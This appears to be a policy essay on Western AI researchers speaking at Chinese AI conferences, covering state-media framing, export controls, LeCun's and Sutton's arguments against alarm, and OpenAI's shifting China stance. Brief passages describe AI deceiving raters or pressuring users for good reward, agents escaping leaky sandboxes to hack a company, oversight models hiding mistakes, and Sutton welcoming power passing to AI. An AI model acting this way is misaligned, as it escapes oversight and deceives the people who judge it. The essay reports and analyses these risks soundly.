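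It was a signed column, and China Daily printed its usual notice that the views were the author's. The newspaper's report on the day of the talk was much fairer, although a China Daily caption called the guests a "stellar cast". The report included Hinton's caveat that he didn't expect countries always to work together against dangerous uses of AI, and it quoted his technical point that the methods for making AI benevolent may be fairly separate from the methods for making it smarter.

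State media rely more often on placement than on misquotation. A Xinhua report on the government's Belt and Road Portal lists the Action Plan and the other official results of the 2025 opening, then turns directly to Hinton under the heading "Mobilizing global wisdom". China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reports that experts "from home and abroad" had reached a consensus on coordinating AI governance. The city's summary of its party secretary's meeting with Hinton and three other guests describes all four as admiring Shanghai's progress. Readers could easily conclude from these reports that Hinton had endorsed the Chinese plan, although none of the reports states this.

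Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was more useful to his hosts. He told the 2025 conference that China's progress over two years had been remarkable and that the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. He also said that most leading Chinese models were open, unlike American ones, according to *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (2025), an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. This was true, and it was also what China tells developing countries when promoting its models. The organisers publicised his conversation in a press release (WAIC, 2025) distributed through a service connected with Xinhua.

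### Restricted companies and a restricted host

The complaint about sanctioned companies has a factual basis. Awesome Capital's *Shanghai conference sets stage for US* (2025) lists Xu Li, the chief executive of SenseTime, alongside Hinton and Schmidt in the line-up for the 2025 main forum. SenseTime makes image-recognition software, and the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Huawei, also listed in 2019, showed a new system of 8,192 linked AI chips at the 2026 conference.

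It is much harder to show that the foreign guests helped these companies. Graylin and colleagues report that removal from American lists was still the request Graylin heard most often from his Chinese contacts in 2026, while Huawei had given up hoping for it. Sharing a programme with a Nobel laureate had evidently not persuaded the US government to remove these companies from its lists. A speaker who objects to a particular company can also decline a panel with it and still speak elsewhere at the conference.

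BAAI's listing in March 2025 raises the more practical question of what speakers can lawfully share, because the restricted organisation is the host. Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI goods, software and technology that fall under American export rules. Those rules don't cover published information or what a speaker presents at a conference open to the interested public. A scientist can therefore lawfully give an open lecture there about published research, but could break the rules by privately giving BAAI's staff unpublished code or designs from an American lab. The listing is not a financial sanction and doesn't forbid anyone to visit BAAI or talk to its staff, but it makes a visit harder to defend at home, given the disputed accusation that BAAI helps China's military. Bengio and Sutton both gave keynotes there in June 2025.

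### How much does China gain?

The prestige argument depends on how much a guest adds to what China would have had anyway. Foreign coverage suggests that guests add something, since a few famous names can evidently make a largely domestic conference look international. OODA Loop's *China lays out its AI vision* cites Schmidt, Bengio and Hinton as evidence that WAIC drew a more global audience in 2025 than in earlier years. But Graham Webster, who attended, writes in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that although quite a lot of people had come from abroad, the great majority looked to be Chinese and the event was heavily focused on China.

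China's models probably help Beijing's bid to lead AI governance far more than Western speakers do. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the bid would lack traction without the models, and points to Kimi K3, a powerful model that Moonshot released just before the 2026 conference. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the conference showed China recruiting friends from outside the West, and that Washington was not even the intended audience. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI. The governments that Beijing is courting will presumably care more about the price of the models and the number of training places than about which Western scientists spoke.

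States that join the World AI Cooperation Organization confer more legitimacy than visiting speakers do, because a signature commits a government. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a commentary from the Central European think tank CEIAS, raises the concern that Serbia's signature helps an organisation that offers an alternative to rights-based AI governance. Hinton's lecture made no such commitment, and he remains free to criticise Beijing.

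### Right about motive, wrong about consequence?

Graylin gives the best-known short answer to the sceptics, though he was discussing proposed deals with Washington, not conferences. His Chinese contacts wanted Washington to take companies off its lists, allow access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and accept joint investment in AI infrastructure. Sceptics reply that Beijing would give up little in such deals and Washington a good deal. Graylin judges them "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He thinks an arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new that it can check. For example, he would accept a conditional trial removal of a few companies from the lists, or safety tests that both countries recognise.

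A speech meets only part of this test. It does very little harm to the United States, because a public lecture transfers no chips or secrets, so the sceptics overstate the consequence. But it also produces nothing that anyone can verify. Li didn't have to promise inspections to share a programme with Hinton, and the plan he brought was written before Hinton spoke. Hinton had helped draft a joint statement that week calling for red lines that countries could verify, and the official plan contains none. The critics are therefore right that guests leave without a commitment, but this is a weak complaint against a scientist, who has no power to offer one in return, and would be a stronger one against a visiting government.

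Graylin applies similar reasoning to WAICO. He thinks China built it to set standards and make poorer countries dependent before the UN can agree on anything binding, but that its programme of training and computing power closely matches what the UN wants to fund. He therefore prefers engagement to a boycott, arguing that if Western countries ignore the organisation, they leave the developing world's AI needs to China. They could instead seek observer status or help write its testing standards.

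Supporters of the talks can make the same argument about speaking at a conference. WAIC will take place whoever declines the invitation, and in 2025 Li would have announced his plan without Hinton. The audience would only have missed Hinton's warning that people may be unable to switch AI off. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a lone refusal would hurt Beijing, but it assumes that a single speaker makes a real difference to what people hear. That is hard to square with the claim that individual guests lend China hardly any prestige, unless the speaker tells the audience something it would not otherwise hear. A guest who merely praises cooperation repeats what Li has already said. Hinton's argument about control arguably did add something, and slides from his talk soon spread through Chinese AI groups on the messaging service WeChat, where people could read them without relying on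 China Daily's coverage.

The sceptics' strongest point is about reporting. A visitor cannot stop a columnist from inventing an endorsement, or an official from summarising four people's remarks as one compliment. Speakers can make an invented endorsement easier to expose by publishing their full text at once and by saying on stage that they support neither government's plan. But few seem likely to say that to a premier who has just announced his government's plan.

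## The view that the talks are science and business, and that the alarm is overdone

Many Western guests at Chinese AI conferences come to explain their research or find partners, and would give much the same talk in Boston or Singapore, though supporters and sceptics both treat their speeches as messages to China. Some of the most famous guests also think the warnings about AI are wrong. That is a separate point, since a chemist can give a purely technical talk and still privately fear AI. A laureate who dismisses that fear in front of officials is making a political argument, whether or not he means to.

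### Research, publicity and customers

Most of the programme at the 2023 BAAI conference was technical, though people remember the event for Altman and Hinton. David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney, speculated that different labs might each build part of an artificial general intelligence, much as a body combines sight and hearing. He also thought the best interfaces might not rely on language alone. The Nobel laureate Arieh Warshel talked about using AI to study catalysis. Synced reports that the conference also invited the creators of T5 and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, and of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images.

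The 2026 conference opened on 12 June with two more talks of this kind. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent the public-key cryptography that protects internet traffic, spoke in person about security and trust when AI agents act on people's behalf. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, spoke about machines that learn by interacting with the world. According to CGTN (2026), he thought the next advances could come from combining deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, with what scientists know about the brain's reward systems. At WAIC a month later, the quantum cryptographer Gilles Brassard and the chemist Omar Yaghi discussed AI as a tool for science, Yicai Global reports.

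The talks are not diplomacy in any useful sense, but the hosts still benefit because they can advertise every prominent speaker, even a cryptographer with no political purpose. In a press release carried by Barchart (2026), BAAI boasts that its conference has hosted 14 Turing Award winners and names Altman among its past speakers, three years after his address.

Other guests have business interests to promote. Tesla makes and sells cars in China, so Musk has an obvious reason to address WAIC, and in his 2023 speech he also presented the company's humanoid robots. Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕* (2023) reports that at the same opening, LeCun told the founder of Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips for cars, that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful. He may well have believed this, but his employer, Meta, was also giving away its own language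 models at the time.

Sutton had several reasons to be in Shanghai in 2026. Three days before his WAIC keynote, Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reported that he was founding a company, Oak Lab. During the conference he told journalists, in an interview published in Jin Yezi's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), that he was raising money for it and that this was going well, although no deal was final. He didn't say whether any of the investors were Chinese. His non-profit institute also has a project in Beijing with a local company, which they call a "robot kindergarten", to build robots tough enough to learn by trial and error for months without breaking. Chinese companies gain from such visits too. AISpeech's *WAIC2025* (2025) advertises a conversation between Sutton and the company's Kai Yu at the 2025 conference.

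### LeCun's argument that machines will be controllable

LeCun made the most detailed case against alarm at BAAI by video on 9 June 2023, the day before Altman and Hinton spoke. PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) includes a rough transcript. LeCun began by criticizing large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

His first complaint was that such a model does a fixed amount of computation between input and output, so it can't spend more on a harder question. His second was that errors accumulate. If each token independently has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. His third was that models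 trained on text learn little about the physical world. A ten-month-old baby is surprised when a toy car seems to float in the air, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but no robot could clear a dinner table.

LeCun proposed a different design, built around a "world model" that predicts the results of actions. The system would estimate the state of the world and propose a sequence of actions. The world model would predict the results, and a "cost" module would score them, with lower scores for better outcomes. The system would adjust its plan until the predicted score was as low as possible before acting. For a large task, it would plan at several levels. A plan to travel from New York to Beijing would include getting to the airport, which would require finding a taxi, which would require standing up from a chair.

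Some of the cost functions would be permanent and would act as guardrails. LeCun argued that designers could guarantee the system respected these guardrails, because it would check every plan against them before acting. He said machines built this way would be "subservient to humans and safe". He admitted that nobody had built one, and gave this as a reason not to worry yet. An engineer in 1930, he said, could not have explained how to make a turbojet safe because no one had invented it, but decades of careful work later made jets extremely reliable.

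### Replies to LeCun

At the talk, Zhu Jun, BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, raised the main difficulty by asking what would happen if the cost module did not work as specified. LeCun answered that designing costs to match human values was "eminently doable", and that a single mistake would not let AI take over the world because engineers would have many ways to test the design before deployment.

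Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the same module in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks the design could lead to controllable and even kind machines, but only if someone solves a hard, open technical problem. LeCun's guarantee ensures that the system pursues a low score, but not that a low score means people are safe. A strong planner searches through many possible actions, so it is likely to find any that get a low score by mistake. If people train the cost module on their own ratings, for example, a plan that deceives the raters may score as low as one that helps them.

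Stuart Russell objects to the turbojet approach for another reason. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he calls it a trap to assume that AI systems will simply arrive and researchers must then make them safe. He wants developers to build only systems with formal mathematical guarantees that they will benefit people. LeCun also wants safety built into the design, so the two differ mainly over how much proof to demand and how dangerous a failure would be. Russell shares some of LeCun's doubts about language models. According to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), he said at the 2023 BAAI conference that GPT-4 did not understand the world, but that he was worried about the apparently unrestrained competition between technology companies.

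Later progress has contradicted much of LeCun's account of what language models can't do. His error formula assumes that a model never notices a mistake, but newer models check and correct their work. They can also write out intermediate steps, which lets them use more computation on harder problems. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) reports that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI merely replays human knowledge "except" in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, because both fields depend on the long chains of reasoning that he thought such models could not manage. His earlier prediction that nobody "in their right mind" would use these models within five years, or by June 2028, now looks very unlikely to come true. His point about the physical world has held up better. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said in June 2026 that robots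 still struggle to judge whether an object is fragile, and his institute launched a world model at that year's conference.

LeCun has also changed his reasons for being calm. In 2023 he told the Beijing audience that if superintelligent systems were going to be language models of the current type, "of course we should be scared", because nobody could control them. The industry stayed with language models, but he did not become more worried. In Seoul he said developers can fine-tune the models so that they don't give dangerous answers.

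LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many leading labs don't understand cybersecurity. He may be right about the cause, but this weakens his 2023 argument, which relied on competent engineers finding the faults before deployment.

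### Sutton's argument that fear is the problem

Sutton is less reassuring than LeCun, although Chinese headlines made him sound more reassuring. On 11 September 2025 he spoke at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a separate event in Shanghai. He said that fear of AI was exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He thought the fear arose partly because AI had become political, with countries competing over it and people worrying about bias, jobs and extinction. He recommended "decentralized cooperation", in which people and AIs work together without needing a common purpose.

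Sutton then predicted that the world would not agree on how to run things, that researchers would eventually create true intelligence, that AI would surpass current human intelligence, and that power would flow to the most intelligent agents. He described this as the next step in the evolution of the universe and urged people to "embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

Hinton would agree with much of this forecast. He fears that people will lose control to more intelligent machines, while Sutton expects the same shift in power but welcomes it. LeCun expects the machines to remain subservient. Sutton's view should not reassure listeners who want humans to stay in charge, and he suggests the change may not be far off. In Shanghai in July 2026 he gave a 50% chance that people would deeply understand intelligence by 2040, and a 10% chance by 2030, according to Jin Yezi's *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*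 (2026).

His remark about motives is also weak evidence. Some companies may gain from talk of danger because it makes their products sound powerful, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real. Hinton had recently left Google when he warned the BAAI conference in 2023. Sutton himself now runs a company that stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. So does LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI Labs.

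Sutton's keynote at WAIC on 17 July 2026 was mostly about science. He praised current AI as useful but said the industry was confusing computing power with intelligence. He argued that language models reproduce what people already know and have no goals or rewards by which to judge their own behaviour. High-quality human data is running out, he said, so the next generation must learn from experience, as AlphaGo did by playing the board game Go against itself. He also criticised the extremes of hype and panic, according to Jin Yezi's *强化学习之父* (2026).

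Byrnes answered this programme in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which responds to a chapter by Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Byrnes agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn from experience, but he "strenuously" disagrees that developers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about them. A language model picks up many human habits from its training text. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* that a system that learns almost entirely from rewards has no such start, and that its behaviour depends on a reward function that someone must write in code. A household robot rewarded whenever its owner reports being satisfied might learn to help, or it might learn to pressure the owner into good reports. If Sutton is right about where AI is going, AI could therefore become harder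 to control.

### What a Chinese listener hears

Western speakers brought no single message for China to accept or exploit. Among the Turing Award winners, LeCun promised obedient machines, Sutton welcomed a transfer of power to them, and Hinton warned that they might take over. At BAAI in 2023, Tegmark spoke straight after LeCun, joked that LeCun's laptop was badly aligned because it had crashed during the talk, and called the race to superintelligence a "suicide race". Chinese officials can cite LeCun to support faster development or Hinton to support stricter controls. In 2026, Sutton sensibly advised young Chinese researchers that science has no absolute authorities, himself included.

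WAIC's organisers don't appear to favour speakers who are unworried about AI. The conference had both Hinton and Sutton in 2025, and both Bengio and Sutton in the main forum in 2026. The organisers seem to care more about speakers' prizes than their opinions. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) advertised nine winners of the Turing Award or Nobel Prize. It said only that Bengio would outline the United Nations' work on AI governance, and didn't mention that he is one of the best-known people warning about AI.

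Sutton also presumably did not tailor his views to please his hosts. A list of his talks, copied by the Korean blog fishpoint, includes a WAIC keynote in July 2023 called "AI Succession". Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that a few weeks before that keynote, Sutton told a Toronto audience that people may one day need to give advanced AI autonomy. His abstract for a 2026 talk in Los Angeles, *The future of AI*, appeals to courage, pride and adventure, as his Shanghai speech did.

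Press coverage is more mixed than the sceptics might expect. China Daily's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) took its headline from Sutton's most soothing line, and the city government's website used the same headline. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) led with his science instead. Six weeks earlier, Jin and Qian (2025) had run the opposite view under the headline *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

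The reports' treatment of cooperation is a clearer sign of selection. In his Los Angeles abstract, Sutton argues against "centralized control based on fear/safety". The Shanghai government's account of his 2025 speech includes Sutton's remarks on cooperation but not this objection, which he may or may not have repeated there. Yicai's short item *理查德·萨顿* (2026) credited him with calling for "multilateral cooperation" and "win-win" results, the standard vocabulary of Chinese diplomacy. Jin Yezi's longer article, published later that afternoon, contains almost the same sentence, so both may have copied a summary. Sutton may have said something similar, but the wording is odd for a man who distrusts central control, and it appeared the day after WAICO's founding in the same city. These few articles can't establish a general pattern, which would require comparing how often Chinese outlets covered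 each speaker and which of the speakers' claims they left out.

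## Altman's 2023 speech and what OpenAI did afterwards

When Sam Altman addressed the BAAI conference in Beijing on 10 June 2023, he ran OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about six months earlier. He could therefore act himself, while most scientists who speak at these conferences can only ask other people to act. OpenAI has since made many statements and several decisions about China, and comparing them with what Altman said in Beijing is probably the best test of whether a speech like this commits the speaker to anything.

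### What Altman asked for

Altman opened the safety and alignment forum by video, during a tour of more than 20 countries. Longport (2023) had advertised the session as his first speech to a Chinese audience. He said that within a decade AI might surpass human experts in nearly every field and produce more than some of the largest companies. According to Synced, he was confident that developers would solve the problems of existing systems, and he spent much of the talk on the risks of more powerful ones.

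Altman wanted countries to agree on norms and standards for artificial general intelligence through an inclusive process, and to apply the same limits everywhere, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023). He also wanted them to build trust that developers were making powerful systems safely, in a way that others could verify. Assurances from OpenAI or Beijing alone would not meet that standard. Altman admitted that this would be difficult and suggested that scientists start by sharing more of their safety findings, while companies kept their intellectual property.

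Altman cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. In the press accounts, he doesn't explain who would inspect AI companies or what the inspectors would look for.

He also recommended research on scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. A person can't read a million lines of code in an afternoon, and may not be able to follow the reasoning of a system that knows more than they do. A second model could search the first model's work for mistakes and show the person which passages to check. The method depends on the second model, which might miss the same mistakes or hide them. Altman cited GPT-4 as evidence that OpenAI's existing methods had already brought its models' answers closer to human values.

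Altman spoke only briefly about politics. He said that great powers have their differences but had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times, and he quoted the Chinese proverb that a journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step.

Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, questioned him afterwards. In his answers, Altman praised China's AI talent. He said that alignment was so difficult that it "requires the best minds from around the world", and he hoped Chinese researchers would make great contributions to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) adds that he said OpenAI would open-source more of its models as part of its work on safety, although he didn't say which or when.

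The remark about open-sourcing was the only promise in the speech that OpenAI could be held to, because Altman addressed everything else to countries or to researchers in general. He didn't offer to sell ChatGPT in China, where OpenAI had never made it available, and no press account reports him criticising American limits on chip exports or offering to slow his own company down. He did call for common rules on the use of AGI, as Science and Technology Daily's version of the passage shows, but Synced's English outline says "API", the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. That error could mislead readers because OpenAI did restrict Chinese access to its API a year later.

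### Applause in Beijing, curiosity in the West

The audience applauded loudly when Altman appeared on the screen. A Chinese researcher in the hall, surnamed Zhang, told Global Times that the rare gathering of Chinese and American scientists confirmed his belief that science has no borders. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences agreed that regulation was urgent but thought geopolitical tension would make international rules hard to write. He wanted "some nations" to remove their barriers. The newspaper put the speech next to a paragraph on the American chip controls of October 2022, so readers could take Altman's call for cooperation as a complaint about Washington.

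Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, returned to the speech on 29 June and reported its main points fairly, but was looser with quotations. It joined Altman's remark about American and Chinese researchers working together to his later remark about Chinese talent, as if they were one continuous statement. It also quoted Wang's comment to Global Times with an extra clause, which said some people in the United States were "hyping" a China threat. That clause doesn't appear in the Global Times article of 11 June, although Wang may have said it in another version. The newspaper thus kept Altman's meaning and used Wang's quotation to blame people in the United States, a milder treatment than the China Daily columnist gave Hinton two years later.

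Western reporters focused mostly on where Altman had spoken. Bloomberg called the speech notable because of BAAI's position in Chinese AI, and noted that Microsoft president Brad Smith had named the academy one of the three leaders in AI innovation. According to a summary in ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, the Wall Street Journal noted that about a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part, alongside speakers from Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, both under American sanctions. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023) was friendlier, and told subscribers that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation on AI.

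The Journal also estimated that China was one to two years behind the United States in generative AI and depended on American innovations. Cooperation therefore seemed to carry little commercial risk for OpenAI in June 2023, since no Chinese company was close to taking its customers.

### The first year: private talks and a blocked connection

OpenAI's first known step after the speech was consistent with it. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, some of them from Tsinghua University, for confidential talks on AI safety in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI didn't advertise the talks, so it probably didn't attend only to win public approval. It might still have gone to learn what Chinese laboratories were doing, or to stay on good terms with governments.

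In May 2024 Altman spoke at length about China to an audience in Washington. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he said OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but also wanted to benefit people living under governments it disagreed with. He said OpenAI's staff argued constantly about how to balance these aims and hadn't settled the question. Asked for examples of the trade-offs, he mentioned where OpenAI should build data centres and where it should refuse to provide its services.

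Altman wanted the United States to lead a "fairly broadly inclusive" coalition to govern AI infrastructure. Members could build their own data centres if they accepted "rules of the club" on the most catastrophic harms, as countries had done with nuclear material. He preferred rules based on safety tests to rules based on how much computing power a developer used, because small models might one day be dangerous too. When asked about China, he said he wasn't an expert, but he hoped both governments wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and thought they should "try really hard" to agree on the most important safety issues.

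These remarks qualify the Beijing speech without contradicting it. Altman still wanted common rules and wanted China to accept them, but he now wanted the United States to lead the process. In Beijing he had described an inclusive process and, in the published accounts, had not said who would run it.

The following month OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block connections to its API from countries and regions it did not support. China had never been on the supported list, so OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule, but many Chinese start-ups had built products on its models through intermediaries or foreign accounts. Altman had promised nothing about access. OpenAI also had security reasons. Altman's Brookings interviewer mentioned that the company had recently acted against five state-affiliated groups that were misusing ChatGPT.

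Still, the decision fits awkwardly with Altman's appeal to Chinese researchers, in which he asked for the world's best minds. A student in Beijing who wanted to study how GPT-4 fails needed to use GPT-4. The student could still work on alignment using papers and other companies' open models, but OpenAI had made it harder for many researchers to study the systems that most needed attention.

### Democratic and authoritarian AI

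On 25 July 2024, two weeks after the block took effect, Altman published an article in the Washington Post that described AI as a contest between a democratic and an authoritarian future. According to Fortune (2024), he warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States, would use AI to keep themselves in power, and might force companies to hand over user data and help make cyberweapons. He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and proposed a global coalition led by the United States.

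Altman had talked about a shared goal in his BAAI speech in Beijing, but in the article he presented the Chinese government as one of the dangers. His proposals had changed less than his tone. He listed four steps, covering security, infrastructure, commercial diplomacy and new ways to set global norms. Under the last, he again mentioned an agency like the IAEA and said that the United States would have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue.

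GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* read the article as a list of requests, with an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. This reading is plausible, because one of the steps in the article was investment in infrastructure. Altman had already said at Brookings that energy and construction were holding up new data centres, that government permits mattered, and that he would like everything built in the United States. Rivalry with China was a good argument for all of this.

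The argument became more prominent after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reports that in December Altman backed the president-elect's ambition to beat China in AI. According to The Japan Times (2025), he then told Trump in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence during Trump's term. He said OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had agreed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that they could get there before Chinese competitors. It is possible to want both to win and to have safety rules, but telling a president that the technology would arrive within four years, and that China might get it first, gave him a reason to hurry.

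At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, reporters asked Altman about China, and he said he would like to work with it. According to TMTPost's *Sam Altman is Open to Work with China*, he thought people should try "as hard as we can", whether or not the American government would allow it, and that it was "really important".

### DeepSeek

By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's and anyone could download. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House science office its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled and compared the risk of relying on its models to that of relying on Huawei. It also suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that endangered users' privacy or created security risks. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial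 general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) includes part of a letter from OpenAI to the same office, alongside an argument that the supposed race between the two countries is a powerful but misleading story.

This is the nearest OpenAI came to contradicting the speech. Altman had asked for the same limits in every country, but his company now proposed a restriction that depended on where a model came from. OpenAI could reply that Chinese law lets the government demand data from companies, so even a neutrally worded privacy rule would exclude most Chinese services. That is a fair point about DeepSeek's app, but a weaker one about models that users download and run on their own computers, since no data need go back to China. Hidden flaws in such models could still be a risk. OpenAI was also asking the US government to restrict a competitor, which is a reason to give less weight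 to its judgement of how dangerous that competitor was.

In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that ill-considered regulation must not slow the United States down, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* When he last testified there, in May 2023, he had suggested that the government license the most powerful models. His position changed, but less than the two hearings suggest. At the end of May 2023, on the same tour as his Beijing speech, he was calling for international rules that did not yet exist, but he also said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed the AI law it was then considering.

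In August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019, keeping its one checkable promise. Altman had told the Beijing audience that releasing models would serve safety. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China’s AI surge* reports that two years later he acknowledged that competition from Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's had influenced the decision to release them. In the same conversation, he said he was worried about China and doubted that export controls would work, because Chinese companies might build their own chip factories or find other ways around them.

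### The return to cooperation in 2026

In February 2026 Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi that the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to new developments, and that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). He told CNBC that month that Chinese companies' progress was "remarkable" and that some were near the frontier (eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026)).

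In May, with Trump on his way to Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a US-led body for global AI governance that China could join. He said one way to build it was to link the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the safety institutes that other countries were setting up. It was unclear whether the Trump administration would welcome global guidelines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, thought some talks with China were worthwhile but expected limited results, because each country still had to protect itself from the other (*OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* (2026)).

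Altman proposed his own international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would set standards, publish impartial analysis of risks and restrain the commercial pressure to race. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. OpenAI had withdrawn such access from Chinese developers in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies the weak point in the comparison with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can examine an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre where a company is training a model.

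His most detailed statement came in an interview with Fortune on 11 September, two weeks before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Trump and Xi would deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, he said, if they agreed on shared standards and testing. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, gives his outline of a deal:

- Both countries would accept rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment, which developers would have to meet before going further.
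- The two countries, or an international body, would check that everyone followed the rules and that neither country was running away with the technology.

He thought the agreement might fit on one page. He also thought that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps upgrading itself, would probably not be enough. He said that each country fears the other will reach superintelligence first, but that neither should risk losing control of AI to win. He expected competition to continue and considered it important, but he believed the two countries could keep their commitment to safety separate from it (The News International's *Altman* (2026)).

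This is much closer to the Beijing speech than anything Altman said in 2024 or 2025, and in some ways it goes further. In 2023 he had asked for verification in general terms, whereas now he wanted rules that would stop a developer from proceeding, and he named loss of control as the danger. But a page only has room for the principle, so the two governments would still have to decide which tests count, who may enter a data centre, and what happens to a company that fails them.

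Neither government was eager for a slowdown. On 14 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering", and Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Many people in China took the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve an American lead, and an engineer at DeepSeek wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI available to everyone. Forlini (2026) reports these reactions in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. They contrast sharply with the applause Altman received in 2023, though researchers are a friendlier audience than a foreign ministry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attracted more of the anger than Altman did, because he had proposed a "speed limit" for AI while repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced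 chips.

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) also cast doubt on whether co-operation was as easy as Altman made it sound. The two governments had held no official talks on AI since 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart them, but AI became just one item in trade negotiations between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng.

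Participants at that meeting did at least discuss a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The following Monday, 21 September, OpenAI proposed shared measures to classify such incidents and common ways to track and report alignment problems, both in testing and after release. Altman was due to present the proposals to the UN Security Council that Wednesday, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about the US working with China and regarded communication as a starting place.

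### Sincere, strategic or consistent?

One explanation is that Altman meant what he said in 2023 and changed his position as circumstances changed. DeepSeek's R1 came too late to be the cause, since it appeared six months after July 2024, when OpenAI blocked the API and Altman wrote about authoritarian AI. The American chip controls came too early, since they were already eight months old when he spoke in Beijing. OpenAI's need for electricity, building permits and political support in the United States did grow between the speech and July 2024. But this explanation doesn't easily account for 2026, when Altman went back to asking for a deal with China even though Chinese companies were stronger than ever.

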